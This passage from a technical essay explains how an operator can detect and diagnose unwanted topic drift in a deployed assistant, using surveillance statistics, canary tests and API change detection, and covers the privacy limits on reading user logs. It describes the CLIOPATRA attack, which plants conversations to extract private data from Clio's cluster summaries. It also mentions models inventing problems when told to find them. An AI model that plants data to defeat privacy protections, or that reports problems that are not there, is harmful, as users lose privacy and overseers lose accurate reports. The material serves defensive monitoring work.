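Controlling the share of false discoveries suits a list that someone reviews in the morning, where a wrong entry wastes a few minutes. Strictly limiting the chance of any false alarm is better for alerts that wake an engineer or for software that automatically restores an old prompt.

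### The record of public-health surveillance

Public-health agencies have watched thousands of count series for decades, and several have published what happened to the alarms. England's syndromic surveillance service counts complaints such as fever and diarrhoea in calls to a health line and in visits to family doctors and emergency departments. *Machine learning to refine decision making within a syndromic surveillance service* (Lake, Colón-González and colleagues, 2019) reports that the service's software analyses more than 12,000 series and raises about 100 alarms a day. Between August 2013 and October 2015 it raised 67,505. Staff alerted public-health colleagues about 62 of these and decided to monitor another 380, so about one alarm in 150 led to any follow-up.

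The service copes by keeping the first check quick. An analyst scores each alarm on its size, whether it is a repeat, whether several data sources show it at once, and whether it goes against the national trend. If the score is high enough, a consultant epidemiologist usually examines the season, the geography, the ages affected and the severity. Fewer than 600 of the alarms have scores from this second stage.

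Lake and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on these records. It flagged 864 alarms for an alert or monitoring, including 365 of the 442 that staff had chosen. Reviewing only those alarms would greatly reduce the work, but the classifier used the consultants' scores as inputs, so it could not have replaced the consultants. It also classified only 32 of the 62 alerts as alerts.

The share of alarms that are real varies widely between systems, partly because the events differ in frequency. Straetemans, Altmann and colleagues (2008), in *Automatic Outbreak Detection Algorithm versus Electronic Reporting System*, compared two years of automatic signals in Germany with outbreaks that local health departments had reported. Only 6.4% of the signals for the bacterium Campylobacter matched a reported outbreak, compared with 75.5% of those for norovirus. The departments had reported 118 Campylobacter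 outbreaks of at least four cases and 4,309 norovirus outbreaks. *Automated surveillance of 911 call data for detection of possible water contamination* reports that a system searching emergency calls for signs of contaminated drinking water raised 85 alarms, about five a month, all of them false. An operator whose assistant is almost never steered should expect a record closer to that of the water system.

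The share of alerts that count as real also depends on the definition of "real". In Ontario, health units took some action after 48% of 1,969 alerts about respiratory illness, according to *Evaluation of the ability of standardized supports to improve public health response*. That action could be as minor as sending a notice to local hospitals, which is a much lower bar than declaring a threat. An operator should record separately whether the theme's rate really rose, whether the model caused the rise and whether anyone had to fix something.

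Even very strict limits can produce false alarms when thousands of series are watched. A programme that monitored deaths in English hospitals tracked 16,470 series, one for each combination of 135 hospital trusts and 122 groups of diagnoses and procedures. Each series had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per year. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* calculates that chance alone could explain up to 49 of the 255 alerts over three years.

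### What reduced the false alarms

The best-documented improvement comes from the laboratory system for England and Wales, which has scanned weekly counts of infectious organisms since the early 1990s. In *An Improved Algorithm for Outbreak Detection in Multiple Surveillance Systems*, Noufaily, Enki and colleagues (2012) found that the system's false-positive rate was too high for two main reasons. The algorithm used too little history, only seven weeks around the same date in each of the previous five years. It also gave too little weight to past high counts, so ordinary peaks looked abnormal. The new versions use all the weeks, adjust for the season, and reduce the weight of only much more extreme counts.

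Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, tested the old algorithm and two new versions on 959 diseases. The share of outbreak-free weeks with a false alarm fell from 1.63% to 0.76% in one version and 0.87% in the other. If nearly all weeks are free of outbreaks, false alarms across all the diseases fell from about 16 a week to seven or eight. But the new versions were less sensitive, detecting 51% and 53% of outbreaks, compared with 57% for the old algorithm. For outbreaks that lasted 11 weeks or more, the average detection delay grew from 1.3 weeks to over 2.4. A score that weighs both false alarms and missed outbreaks still favoured the new versions.

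Minimum counts remove many trivial alarms. The English algorithms ignore an organism with fewer than five cases in four weeks, and the Dutch system has a similar rule. An operator could ignore any theme with fewer than, say, five mentions in the hour. Many themes normally appear once a day, and this rule would stop a few mentions of one from raising an alarm.

Ranking the alarms also helps. The laboratory system gives each organism an exceedance score:

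score = (observed count − expected count) / (alarm limit − expected count)

A theme with 10 expected mentions, a limit of 24 and 38 observed mentions scores 2. Enki, Noufaily and colleagues (2013), in *Automated Biosurveillance Data from England and Wales, 1991–2011*, studied 3,303 types of organism whose average frequencies ranged from about one in a thousand weeks to a thousand a week. Given this range, they write, ranking them correctly arguably matters more than hitting an exact false-alarm rate. Staff can then work down the list until they run out of time.

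No single algorithm has solved this problem. In the simulations in *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks*, methods with few false alarms missed most outbreaks, and methods that caught most outbreaks raised more false alarms than investigators could handle. The Dutch system therefore runs a seven-day window and a four-week window together. In tests on salmonella data, adding the four-week window produced 10% more signals, which came from slowly growing outbreaks that the seven-day window would have missed.

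### Breadth and persistence as filters

The table lists common causes of alarms that are statistically correct but do not come from steering, and shows whether two extra conditions would remove those alarms. The first is breadth, measured on unsolicited mentions, and the second is that the rise lasts two consecutive hours.

| Cause | Typical pattern | Removed by breadth? | Removed by persistence? |
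|---|---|---|---|
| News | Prompts and responses rise together for days | Usually | No |
| Holidays | Seasonal themes rise on a known date | Not if the assistant adds greetings to all kinds of answers | No |
| Product launch | New users or a new feature change the mix of requests | Sometimes | No |
| Viral prompt | Thousands of people send nearly the same text | Usually | Only if the craze is brief |
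| Classifier update | Counts jump at the time of the update and stay there | No | No |

The operator can use a calendar to account for holidays and launches. For classifier updates, the operator can run the old and new versions on the same responses and adjust the baseline before switching. Delays in logging can also cause alarms. Enki and colleagues found in 2013 that some laboratories sent their results in batches, which made counts by date of report noisier than counts by date of sample. An operator avoids this by counting each response in the hour the model wrote it.

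Requiring breadth adds almost no delay when the steering is broad. Suppose the operator requires at least ten of the 53 request categories to contain two or more unsolicited mentions. After the tenfold jump, about 27 categories do so in the first hour. The shift to 15 mentions an hour adds five an hour, but over the 14 hours that an accumulating chart needs to detect the shift anyway, the 70 extra mentions would put at least two in about 20 categories. However, steering confined to one subject, such as answers about elections, never passes the test. The operator should therefore require breadth for alarms that wake people and send narrow alarms to the daytime list.

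Requiring two consecutive high hours delays detection of the tenfold jump by one hour, but it lets the operator lower the trigger. If hours are independent, a trigger of at least 23 mentions in each of two consecutive hours gives one false alarm about every three months across the 5,000 themes, whereas a trigger of at least 30 in a single hour gives one every 33 days. The average delay in detecting a shift to 30 mentions an hour rises only from 1.9 hours to 2.3. Long-running news stories break the independence assumption and would make the real false-alarm rate higher.

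Smaller batches make the extra wait much shorter. An operator who counts every five minutes and requires at least seven mentions in each of two consecutive batches would catch the tenfold jump in about 16 minutes on average. If batches are independent, false alarms would occur about once every two and a half years.

The English records give some idea of which condition is more informative. Of the four first-stage scores that Lake and colleagues examined, the size of the excess was most closely related to the final decision, closely followed by whether the alarm appeared in several data sources. Repetition was much less informative. The comparison is somewhat circular, because staff used these scores to make the decision.

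### Calibration with past traffic and inserted drifts

Formulas for false-alarm rates leave out much of what happens in real traffic, so the operator should also replay past data. It runs the monitor over stored counts hour by hour, using only the baseline that would have existed at the time, and counts the alarms outside known incidents. It can then adjust the limits until its staff can handle the number of alarms. The developers of the water-contamination system did something similar when health officials found five alarms a month too many. They examined about 14 months of past data and added a further condition for raising an alarm.

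Replay is less useful for checking very strict limits. Eight weeks of traffic contain 6.7 million hourly counts for 5,000 themes, but a limit that gives one false alarm a month would produce only about two in that time, and the operator might easily see none or five. The operator can accurately measure the false alarm rate of looser limits, such as one that gives ten alarms a day, and see how quickly the rate falls as the limit rises.

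To find out what the monitor misses, the operator has to insert drifts of known size. In 2016, Enki and colleagues used a method that keeps both the background and the outbreaks realistic. They separated each disease's history into ordinary counts and outbreaks, moved the outbreaks forward by 12 months, and added them back to the ordinary counts. The seasons still matched, and the researchers knew when each outbreak began. An operator could likewise add the recorded rise from a past incident to the counts of a quiet month.

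Adding numbers to a count tests only the chart. To test the classifiers and the breadth measure as well, the operator can have a model rewrite 90 of an hour's 100,000 stored responses so that they bring up the theme. For an even more realistic test, the operator can run past prompts through a private copy of the assistant with an altered system prompt. The tests should vary the size of the drift, the segment and the time of day, and include drifts that suppress a theme. With 200 inserted drifts of one kind, an estimated detection rate of 90% has a standard error of about two percentage points.

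Tests with inserted drifts cannot show what share of alarms will be real, because the tester decides how many drifts there are. In *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection*, which used simulated outbreaks, about 99% of the alarms from the algorithm used by England's syndromic service were correct. In the service's own records, staff judged about 0.1% of alarms important enough for an alert. The two studies define a correct alarm differently, but much of the gap is presumably because outbreaks were more frequent in the simulations. The operator should estimate the detection rate and the delay from inserted drifts, and the number of false alarms from replay. It will have to assume a rate of real incidents until it has several years of its own records.

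## Telling a change in the model from a change in what users ask

An alarm shows only that a count has risen. Before rolling back a release, the operator needs evidence that the responses really changed, that the theme now appears more often in responses to the same requests, and that a particular release caused the change.

The operator can check whether the classifier has changed by running the current version on stored responses from an ordinary hour. If it finds 100 mentions where it used to find 10, the classifier has changed and the assistant may be working as before.

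Showing that the model is at fault is harder. The unsolicited-mention rate helps, but news can raise it too. After an earthquake, people who ask about flights to the affected city may get a warning they did not request, because the assistant searched the web and found reports of the damage. Their prompts do not mention the earthquake, but the model is behaving as it should.

### Old and new versions side by side

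The best evidence comes from running the old and new versions at the same time. In a canary test, software randomly assigns a small share of users to the new release and compares them with users of the old version. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how Netflix does this. Because the assignment is random, news reaches both groups alike, so a difference between them too large to be chance must come from the release.

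The estimate is a subtraction:

effect of the release = rate in the new version − rate in the old version

Suppose the operator samples 50,000 responses an hour from each version.

| | Old version | New version | Difference | Typical chance variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal hour | 5 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| News event | 50 | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| Faulty release | 5 | 50 | 45 | 7 |

Subtraction can mislead if the groups differ from the start. Suppose paying users get the new version first, and the theme normally appears in 8 of their 50,000 responses and in 4 of 50,000 responses to other users. If a news story multiplies both rates by ten, the counts rise to 80 and 40, and the gap grows from 4 to 40 even though the new version didn't cause the increase. Comparing ratios solves this, since both groups rose tenfold. But if paying users follow the news more closely, their rate will rise by a larger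 factor and the ratio will mislead too. Randomly assigning users to versions avoids both problems.

Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, use ratios in a test that needs no forecast of the normal rate. It looks only at which version each mention came from. If ρ is the new version's share of the sampled responses and r is its rate divided by the old version's rate, then:

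new version's share of mentions = ρr / (ρr + 1 − ρ)

A news story that multiplies both versions' mention rates by the same factor doesn't change the share of mentions that comes from each version. If the new version gets a tenth of the traffic and has no fault, it should produce about 10% of the mentions on any day. If its rate is ten times the old version's, it should produce about 53%, or 10 of the hour's 19 mentions in the running example. If both versions were equally likely to mention the theme, the new one would produce 10 or more of the 19 mentions about once in 250,000 such hours.

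Engineers want to check such a test repeatedly, but checking an ordinary test ten times as the data accumulate raises the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 19%. Lindon and colleagues found that Netflix's developers were repeatedly checking tests designed for a single use. Lindon and Malek's test updates the odds in favour of a difference after every mention. If the operator stops when the odds reach 1,000 to 1, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most one in 1,000, however often anyone looks. With equal weight on every possible share beforehand, 10 mentions out of 19 give odds of about 14,000 to 1.

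Lindon and Malek report that this method took less than a second to detect a bug that affected about 60% of devices at a large streaming company. It counted successful playback starts, which are far more common than a theme that appears once in 10,000 responses, so an assistant's operator will usually need minutes or hours to detect a change.

The two groups must also be the sizes the operator intended. If the new version was meant for 10% of users but 12% of the users in the log have it, the assignment or the logging is faulty, and the comparison may be invalid. The operator should check this by counting users rather than messages, because a new version can change how many messages each person sends.

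A canary test also limits the damage. At ChatGPT's 2025 volume, the tenfold jump adds about 112,500 mentions an hour if everyone has the faulty version, but about 1,100 if 1% of users do. One percent of the traffic is still 1.25 million responses an hour, so the operator can easily sample 50,000 of them. However, the comparison can reveal only changes in what the operator measures. OpenAI later wrote that the A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o lacked "the right signals".

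### When everyone gets the change at once

An edit to the system prompt often reaches every server within minutes, so no group stays on the old prompt for comparison. The operator can then compare only the hours before and after the edit, which doesn't show whether a faulty edit or a news event caused the topic shift.

One precaution is to keep a random 1% of users on the previous model version and prompt for a few days after each change. This fails if the change comes from something both groups share, such as the search index or the routing software.

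Replaying conversations can partly replace the missing comparison group. OpenAI does this before releases with Deployment Simulation, which removes the old model's answer from a recent conversation and has a candidate model write a new one. After an alarm, an operator could take 100,000 prompts from before the rise and 100,000 from after it, and run both sets through the old and current configurations. If news caused the rise, both configurations would produce about 10 mentions of the topic on the earlier prompts and about 100 on the later ones. If an edit to the configuration caused it, the old configuration would produce about 10 mentions on each set, and the current one would produce about 100 on each.

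Williams and colleagues tested how well such replays predict behaviour after a release. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. Inconsistencies in regenerating the answers caused more error than differences between the conversations, so the operator should regenerate both sets of answers in the same test environment instead of comparing new replays with old logs. A replay with stored search results also cannot reveal that someone has altered a web page, because both configurations read the same copy.

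### Fixed test prompts

An operator can remove users from the comparison by repeatedly sending the same prompts through the live system. If the answers change, the cause cannot be a shift in what people ask.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, made such monitoring extremely cheap. An API is the interface through which outside software calls a model. Before choosing each token, a model calculates a probability for every token it knows, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. The monitor sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records these log probabilities. They fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, partly because servers process requests in batches of varying size, so the monitor uses a permutation test:

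1. Collect the same number of replies from two periods.
2. Average each token's log probability within each period.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences to get a score, S.
4. Recalculate S for many random shuffles of the replies. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which S is at least as large as the real score.

If two tokens differ by 0.12 and 0.04, S is 0.08. If only 3 of 1,000 shuffles reach 0.08, the p-value is 0.003.

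The team tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small open models. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning, which is one adjustment of the weights based on one example. It was less reliable at detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that makes much smaller changes to the weights. Overall, it gave an altered model a higher score than an unaltered one 91.5% of the time, compared with 87.8% for a method that uses 100 algebra questions and 67.0% for one that compares longer answers. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 and $146 for the other two.

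The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints, each a model offered by a particular provider, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. All but three involved models with public weights, which users might expect to stay the same. Of the four providers whose responses the paper describes, two declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, so there is no way to tell how many of the 37 changes were real. The monitor compared one day's replies with the next day's, which is too slow to detect a change within hours, but an operator could send the prompt every minute for about $8 a year.

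Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, they therefore developed a method that needs only the reply. It uses border inputs, which are prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token. At temperature zero, when a model chooses its most likely token, most prompts always get the same first token. A border input sometimes gets one of the tied tokens and sometimes the other, and even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie.

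The monitor finds border inputs by sending many short prompts three times each and keeping those that get different replies. It records 50 replies to each of five border inputs as a reference, and each later check needs only three replies to each. If a prompt's two possible reply tokens are equally likely, all three replies match a quarter of the time by chance. This happens for all five prompts at once in about one in 1,000 checks if the model hasn't changed, but in every check after a change that breaks all five ties.

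In tests on altered models, this method ranked an altered model above an unaltered one 90% of the time, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The closest competitor that also used only replies reached 88% and cost $67. The researchers found border inputs on 78% of the 131 commercial endpoints they searched. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed that one of these occurred when the company redirected requests for a Mistral model to a larger model.

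Both methods show that something changed but not which theme, if any, became more common. A harmless change of hardware can also trigger them. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar monitor that compares the embeddings of 800 short replies. One of its alarms occurred after a provider switched hardware suppliers because a machine had failed. In controlled tests, the monitor caught most changes at the next hourly check, but it took 18 checks to detect a slight reduction in sampling temperature.

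None of the three teams reported a controlled test of editing the system prompt, which is the fastest cause of sudden drift. An edit changes the text that comes before the test prompt in the model's input, so it should usually shift the log probabilities, but it is unknown how reliably it does so.

Test prompts also miss changes in parts of the system they don't pass through. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) distinguishes changes to the model, changes to the system around it, such as prompts and routing, and differences between products, such as a chatbot and an API. Anthropic's three faults in the spring of 2026 affected Claude Code and two related products but not the API, so a monitor that queried only the API would have missed them all. One fault appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so a one-letter prompt cannot reproduce it.

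An operator should therefore send test prompts through every product, personality and language, as a customer would. This costs more because each request includes the product's system prompt. With a system prompt of 2,000 tokens, hourly checks would still cost only about $53 a year per segment at GPT-4.1's prices.

Ordinary questions can also reveal the theme. If steering affects one answer in five, twenty fixed questions about sport, cooking and software will produce about four mentions. In the running example, only one response in 1,000 contains the theme even after the jump, so the same questions, asked hourly, would produce one mention every 50 hours on average.

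### Finding the affected segment

Once the operator suspects the model, it can compare the theme's rate across segments. If m is a segment's share of the mentions and s is its share of the responses, then:

rate in the segment ÷ rate elsewhere = (m / s) ÷ ((1 − m) / (1 − s))

This formula gives the factor of 78 for goblins in the Nerdy personality. OpenAI reasoned that a broad internet trend would have spread more evenly across personalities. A high ratio alone does not prove that the personality was responsible, because people who choose it may talk about fantasy games more. The operator should also check how much each segment has risen above its own baseline.

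The table shows an invented hour after a tenfold jump.

| Segment | Share of responses | Normal mentions | Mentions now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 70% | 7 | 7 |
| Version B | 30% | 3 | 93 |
| English | 40% | 4 | 40 |
| Other languages | 60% | 6 | 60 |
| App | 50% | 5 | 77 |
| Website | 50% | 5 | 23 |

Language is irrelevant, since mentions rose tenfold in both language groups. Version B is clearly affected. The app seems to be affected too, but only because version B handles more of its traffic. Within the app, version A still produces two or three mentions an hour. The operator can see this only by splitting the traffic by model version and by whether it came through the app at the same time.

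Faults are harder to separate when several occur at once. Anthropic's three changes to Claude Code affected different parts of the traffic on different schedules, so the combined effect looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation". Estimating a separate changepoint for each traffic segment makes such overlaps easier to see.

### Matching the rise to a recorded change

The operator next compares the estimated changepoint with its records of changes to prompts, models and configuration. At a company that makes 40 changes a day, the chance that an unrelated change falls within any given ten minutes is about one in four. If only a tenth of the changes involve version B, the chance that an unrelated change involving version B falls within those ten minutes is below 3%.

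The records need to identify exact versions. Abraham and Bucknall point out that DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" while replacing the model behind it several times. An operator that logs only such a name cannot tell which model wrote a response. Storing checksums for the weights and system prompt behind each response is safer. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file does. If a checksum matched no approved version, the operator could detect an unauthorized edit like the one to Grok in May 2025, even if nobody had recorded it.

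If no internal change explains the drift, the cause may be an altered web page or a news story. The operator can also check what the responses have in common, such as a search result that most of them used.

Finding the responsible release is usually much faster than finding out why it failed. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause of the bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning. An operator can restore the previous version first and study the faulty one afterwards.

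### A time budget for the running example

The table follows the tenfold jump from a faulty prompt edit to its reversal, with the theme counted every five minutes.

| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Responses reach the monitoring system | 2 minutes | Assumption |
| Software judges a batch | 3 minutes | Assumption |
| Two consecutive batches contain at least seven mentions | 16 minutes | Calculation, assuming a perfect classifier |
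| An engineer sees the alarm and starts work | 10 minutes | Assumption |
| The engineer checks the classifier, versions and segments | 20 minutes | Assumption |
| The engineer finds the matching change | 10 minutes | Assumption |
| A manager approves the rollback | 10 minutes | Assumption |
| The old prompt reaches every server | 10 minutes | Assumption |

The total is 81 minutes, during which the assistant produces about 150,000 extra mentions at the 2025 volume. The alarm comes after only 21 minutes. The other 60 depend mainly on people, and the assumptions about them are optimistic. xAI must have taken at least three hours in July 2025. If the operator took three hours after the alarm, the total would be about three hours and twenty minutes.

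Restoring old weights takes far longer. OpenAI took about a day to roll back the flattering GPT-4o because it wanted to keep the service stable. If traffic moved back to the old version evenly over that time, the running example would produce about 1.5 million extra mentions. An emergency edit to the system prompt can reduce the harm in the meantime.

### Deciding whether to roll back

A needless rollback removes the new version's improvements and may bring back a security flaw that the new version fixed. It can also bring back bad instructions, as the update to Grok did in July 2025.

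Let p be the probability that the release is at fault, R the cost of a needless rollback, and H the harm from the additional steering if the operator waits for more evidence. Rolling back at once is better when:

p > R / (R + H)

If waiting would take two hours and a needless prompt reversal is as bad as half an hour of steering, the operator should reverse the edit when p is above 20%. By the earlier estimate, about 13% of alarms are real if false alarms come monthly, so an engineer should check first. If false alarms come yearly, about 64% are real, and software could reverse the edit automatically. A needless rollback of the model's weights might be as bad as ten hours of steering, which would raise the threshold to 83%. These figures are assumptions, and they depend heavily on the theme, because two hours of a racist conspiracy theory can do far more harm than two hours of goblins.

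When the evidence is unclear, the operator can restore the old prompt for a random half of users, which creates the missing comparison group. If the edit is the cause, this immediately halves the steering. By sampling ten times as many responses as usual, the operator would then find about 8 mentions in the restored half and 83 in the other within ten minutes. If both halves produce about 83, the edit is not the cause, and the operator can reapply it for everyone.

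## What privacy allows an operator to inspect

An engineer investigating an alarm will want to read the conversations behind it, but often has no right to. People tell assistants about illnesses, debts and failing marriages, and few expect a company employee to read along. Company policy, contracts with business customers and data-protection law add further limits. These limits hinder diagnosis far more than detection. The operator can detect drift using only counts, which software can produce without showing anyone a conversation, but seeing the text helps a great deal in finding out why a theme has spread.

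### Who may read the logs

Removing names from transcripts does not make them safe to share. Northeastern Global News (2026) reports that a researcher, Li, identified a scientist from interviews that Anthropic had published without attribution. Li had the first results within a day of the release and called the process "surprisingly easy". Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to publication. Users of an assistant have not agreed to this, and their conversations can contain as many identifying clues.

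In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation covers all information about identifiable people. A company needs a legal basis for each use of such information, has to tell people about the use, and may process no more than the purpose requires. Anonymous information falls outside the regulation. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, has drafted guidelines on what counts as anonymous. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) summarizes the draft's three criteria:

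- No combination of attributes in the data is unique to one person.
- Nobody can match the data to information about the same person held elsewhere.
- The data support no specific, meaningful conclusion about an individual.

An hourly count of goblin mentions across all traffic easily meets these criteria, but a count of one in a tiny segment may not. Producing the counts also involves processing personal data, so the operator needs a legal basis for that step even if no employee sees the text.

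Anthropic's rules are stricter for research than for safety work. In research, its staff use Clio, which clusters summaries of conversations. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, this gives employees no access to raw conversations. For safety investigations, Tamkin and colleagues report, the company switches off some of Clio's protections and can link the results to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorized staff see those results, and a few of them may read conversations that software has flagged. An operator would do well to decide before the first drift alarm whether such alarms count as research or as safety work, since this affects what its staff can inspect.

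An operator cannot inspect some traffic at all. Clio's published studies exclude Anthropic's business customers, including everyone who uses Claude through the API. Some organizations have zero-retention agreements, under which the operator does not keep their conversations. Clio's safety runs cover part of the API traffic but omit trusted organizations with such agreements. If a faulty prompt or server affected only those customers, Clio would not detect it. An operator can partly fill this gap by sending fixed test prompts through its business products, which requires no customer data. It could also count words while the model writes each response and store only the totals, if the customer's contract permits it.

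### Diagnosis without transcripts

The privacy rules that slowed Anthropic's engineers in 2025 also make the monitoring tools harder to check. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups wrote questions for a model to answer about each conversation. A badly worded question can lead the model to miscategorize conversations, and such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the originals. The groups therefore tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with AI models. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's conversations. In one case, Anthropic withheld all the answers to a question because it strongly suspected the wording was at fault.

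The pilot showed that a model required to find a problem in every conversation will find one, however trivial. An operator who asks a model which subjects the assistant raised uninvited should therefore allow "none" as an answer. If the model invented a digression in 1% of the hourly sample, it would add 1,000 false entries to the 90 real ones.

Engineers can do much of the diagnosis without reading private text. They can compare segments and match the changepoint to the deployment record using only counts. They can also run public prompts through the current configuration. If one response in 1,000 now contains the theme, 10,000 prompts from WildChat will produce about ten examples that anyone in the company may read. This second method fails when the theme appears only in unusual circumstances, such as sessions left idle for an hour, or in response to requests that are rare in the public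 data.

If someone has to look at real conversations, the operator can start with those that users have submitted as feedback. Software can also show an engineer only the category of the request and the sentence that contains the theme. That is usually enough to recognize a stray remark about farm attacks in an answer about baseball.

### Clio's four layers of protection

Tamkin and colleagues describe four layers that are meant to keep private information out of what an analyst sees:

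1. The model that summarizes each conversation has instructions to omit private information.
2. Clio discards any cluster that contains too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
3. The model that names and describes the clusters has instructions to omit private information as well.
4. Another model reads the descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals something private.

To measure how much private information gets through, the team had a model rate text from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody). Text that points to a specific organization or small community gets a 2. The team counted ratings of 1 and 2 as private. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions were private by this measure.

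This is encouraging, but the test of the final step was small. If clusters averaged 100 conversations, as in the paper's cost estimate, there were only about 50 descriptions to rate, and finding no leak among 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The rating model correctly rated about 98% of 1,237 test examples, many of which the team had written to be difficult. But three of the four layers rely on language models (the fourth, the minimum cluster size, is a simple count), and the paper acknowledges that failures at different stages could occur together.

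The protections also remove detail that a drift monitor could use. Clio may miss discussions of some public figures and organizations, so it might not have shown that Grok had stopped naming Elon Musk as a spreader of misinformation. It also does not support analysis by geography, so drift in one country would be visible only if it stood out within a language or across all conversations.

### What a minimum cluster size hides

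*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) uses the example of Clio discarding clusters with fewer than 50 conversations. If Clio used that threshold and ran on each hourly sample separately, a theme with 10 mentions an hour would never appear, because the chance of 50 or more in one hour is practically zero. If the rate jumped to 100 an hour, the fiftieth mention would arrive after about half an hour, and the theme would become visible.

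The minimum thus works like a very strict alarm limit, because both chance and moderate shifts almost never produce 50 mentions in an hour. If a topic rose from 10 to 30 mentions an hour, it would reach 50 in only about one hour in 1,900, or once every 80 days. The problem is worse in small segments. In a personality with 2.5% of the traffic, even a tenfold jump would bring only 2.5 mentions an hour, so collecting 50 would take 20 hours.

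Pooling several hours makes rarer themes visible. A full day contains about 240 mentions at the normal rate, so the operator can use daily runs to learn what is normal and hourly runs to catch large jumps. A classifier can count an already named theme directly, without clustering.

The operator has to be careful with small numbers, because people can sometimes work out a hidden count by subtraction. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations, 70% of which show low frustration and 29% medium. The remaining conversation must show high frustration, even if the report leaves that category out. The company does not regard this as a privacy violation unless it exposes a person, a small group or an organization.

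Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially for future studies with outside researchers. With a minimum of 500, the jump to 100 mentions an hour would take five hours to appear. Sampling ten times as many responses would bring the delay back to half an hour.

### The challenge to Clio

Annamalai and colleagues tested whether an outsider who adds conversations to the data could defeat all the layers at once. They attacked a local copy of Clio rather than the live service. They ran it on public conversations mixed with synthetic medical ones and tried to infer each invented patient's illness from the cluster descriptions. Knowing only the patient's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the illness in up to 65% of cases, and the answers they gave were almost always correct.

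The 65% comes from a copy of Clio that ran on Qwen models, which Clio's prompts weren't designed for. With Claude models, the figure was 17%. These tests used about 1,000 conversations, far fewer than a real Clio run. With 100,000 conversations, Claude models and five known symptoms, the attack succeeded for two of the 100 targets. The team argues that even this is serious, because privacy has to hold for every user, not just the average one. They left Clio's final audit out of the main tests, examined it separately and found it unreliable.

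Anthropic acknowledged that such attacks pose a risk but questioned whether anyone could carry them out in practice. In August 2026, it published results from its pilot with groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group had Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, analyse about 250,000 conversations. Before publication, Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London the clusters, $1,000 in Claude credits and two weeks to identify someone. They identified nobody, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software.

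The appendix also explains why Anthropic considers planted conversations impractical. Anthropic reveals the sampling period only after a study, so an attacker would not know when to plant them. The conversations would also have to be selected at random from a huge volume of traffic, form a large enough cluster, and pass both automated and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance, and that malicious users reportedly already insert conversations in very large numbers.

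These findings are compatible. The Imperial team examined finished clusters from data that, as far as anyone knows, contained no planted conversations, so its audit provides little evidence about an attacker who plants conversations before the data is clustered.

Unlike a research study, a drift monitor runs all the time, so an attacker would not have to guess the sampling period. People also cannot review every cluster at that pace. An hourly sample of 100,000 conversations makes about 1,000 clusters, and reading each description for ten seconds would take almost three hours. But the output goes only to a few employees, and an attacker who cannot see the clusters learns nothing from them. The risk would be greatest if the operator published a live dashboard.

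### Differential privacy and Urania

Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee in place of such judgements about what attackers can do. In words, the definition in Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, is that for any possible result:

probability of the result with a record ≤ e^ε × probability without it + δ

The same must hold with the two probabilities exchanged. ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller value means stronger privacy. δ allows for a very small chance of failure and can be zero. With ε at 1 and δ at zero, no result is more than about 2.7 times as likely with the record as without it. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that a particular conversation is in the data can then be at most about 23% sure after seeing the published result, whatever else they know.

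The guarantee is practical because later processing of a private result cannot weaken it, and because the privacy budgets of separate releases add up to a bound on the total privacy loss.

Urania, which a team at Google developed, applies differential privacy to conversation summaries. Software first finds cluster centres with a noisy version of k-means. It then adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips clusters whose noisy size is too small. For each of a sample of conversations in a cluster, a language model chooses up to five keywords from a list of about 200. The software counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent ones. Another model writes the cluster's description from these keywords alone, so an instruction planted in a conversation cannot make it repeat someone's words. The total privacy budget is the sum of the budgets for the clustering, the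 cluster sizes and the keyword counts. The guarantee covers a single conversation, not everything one person has written.

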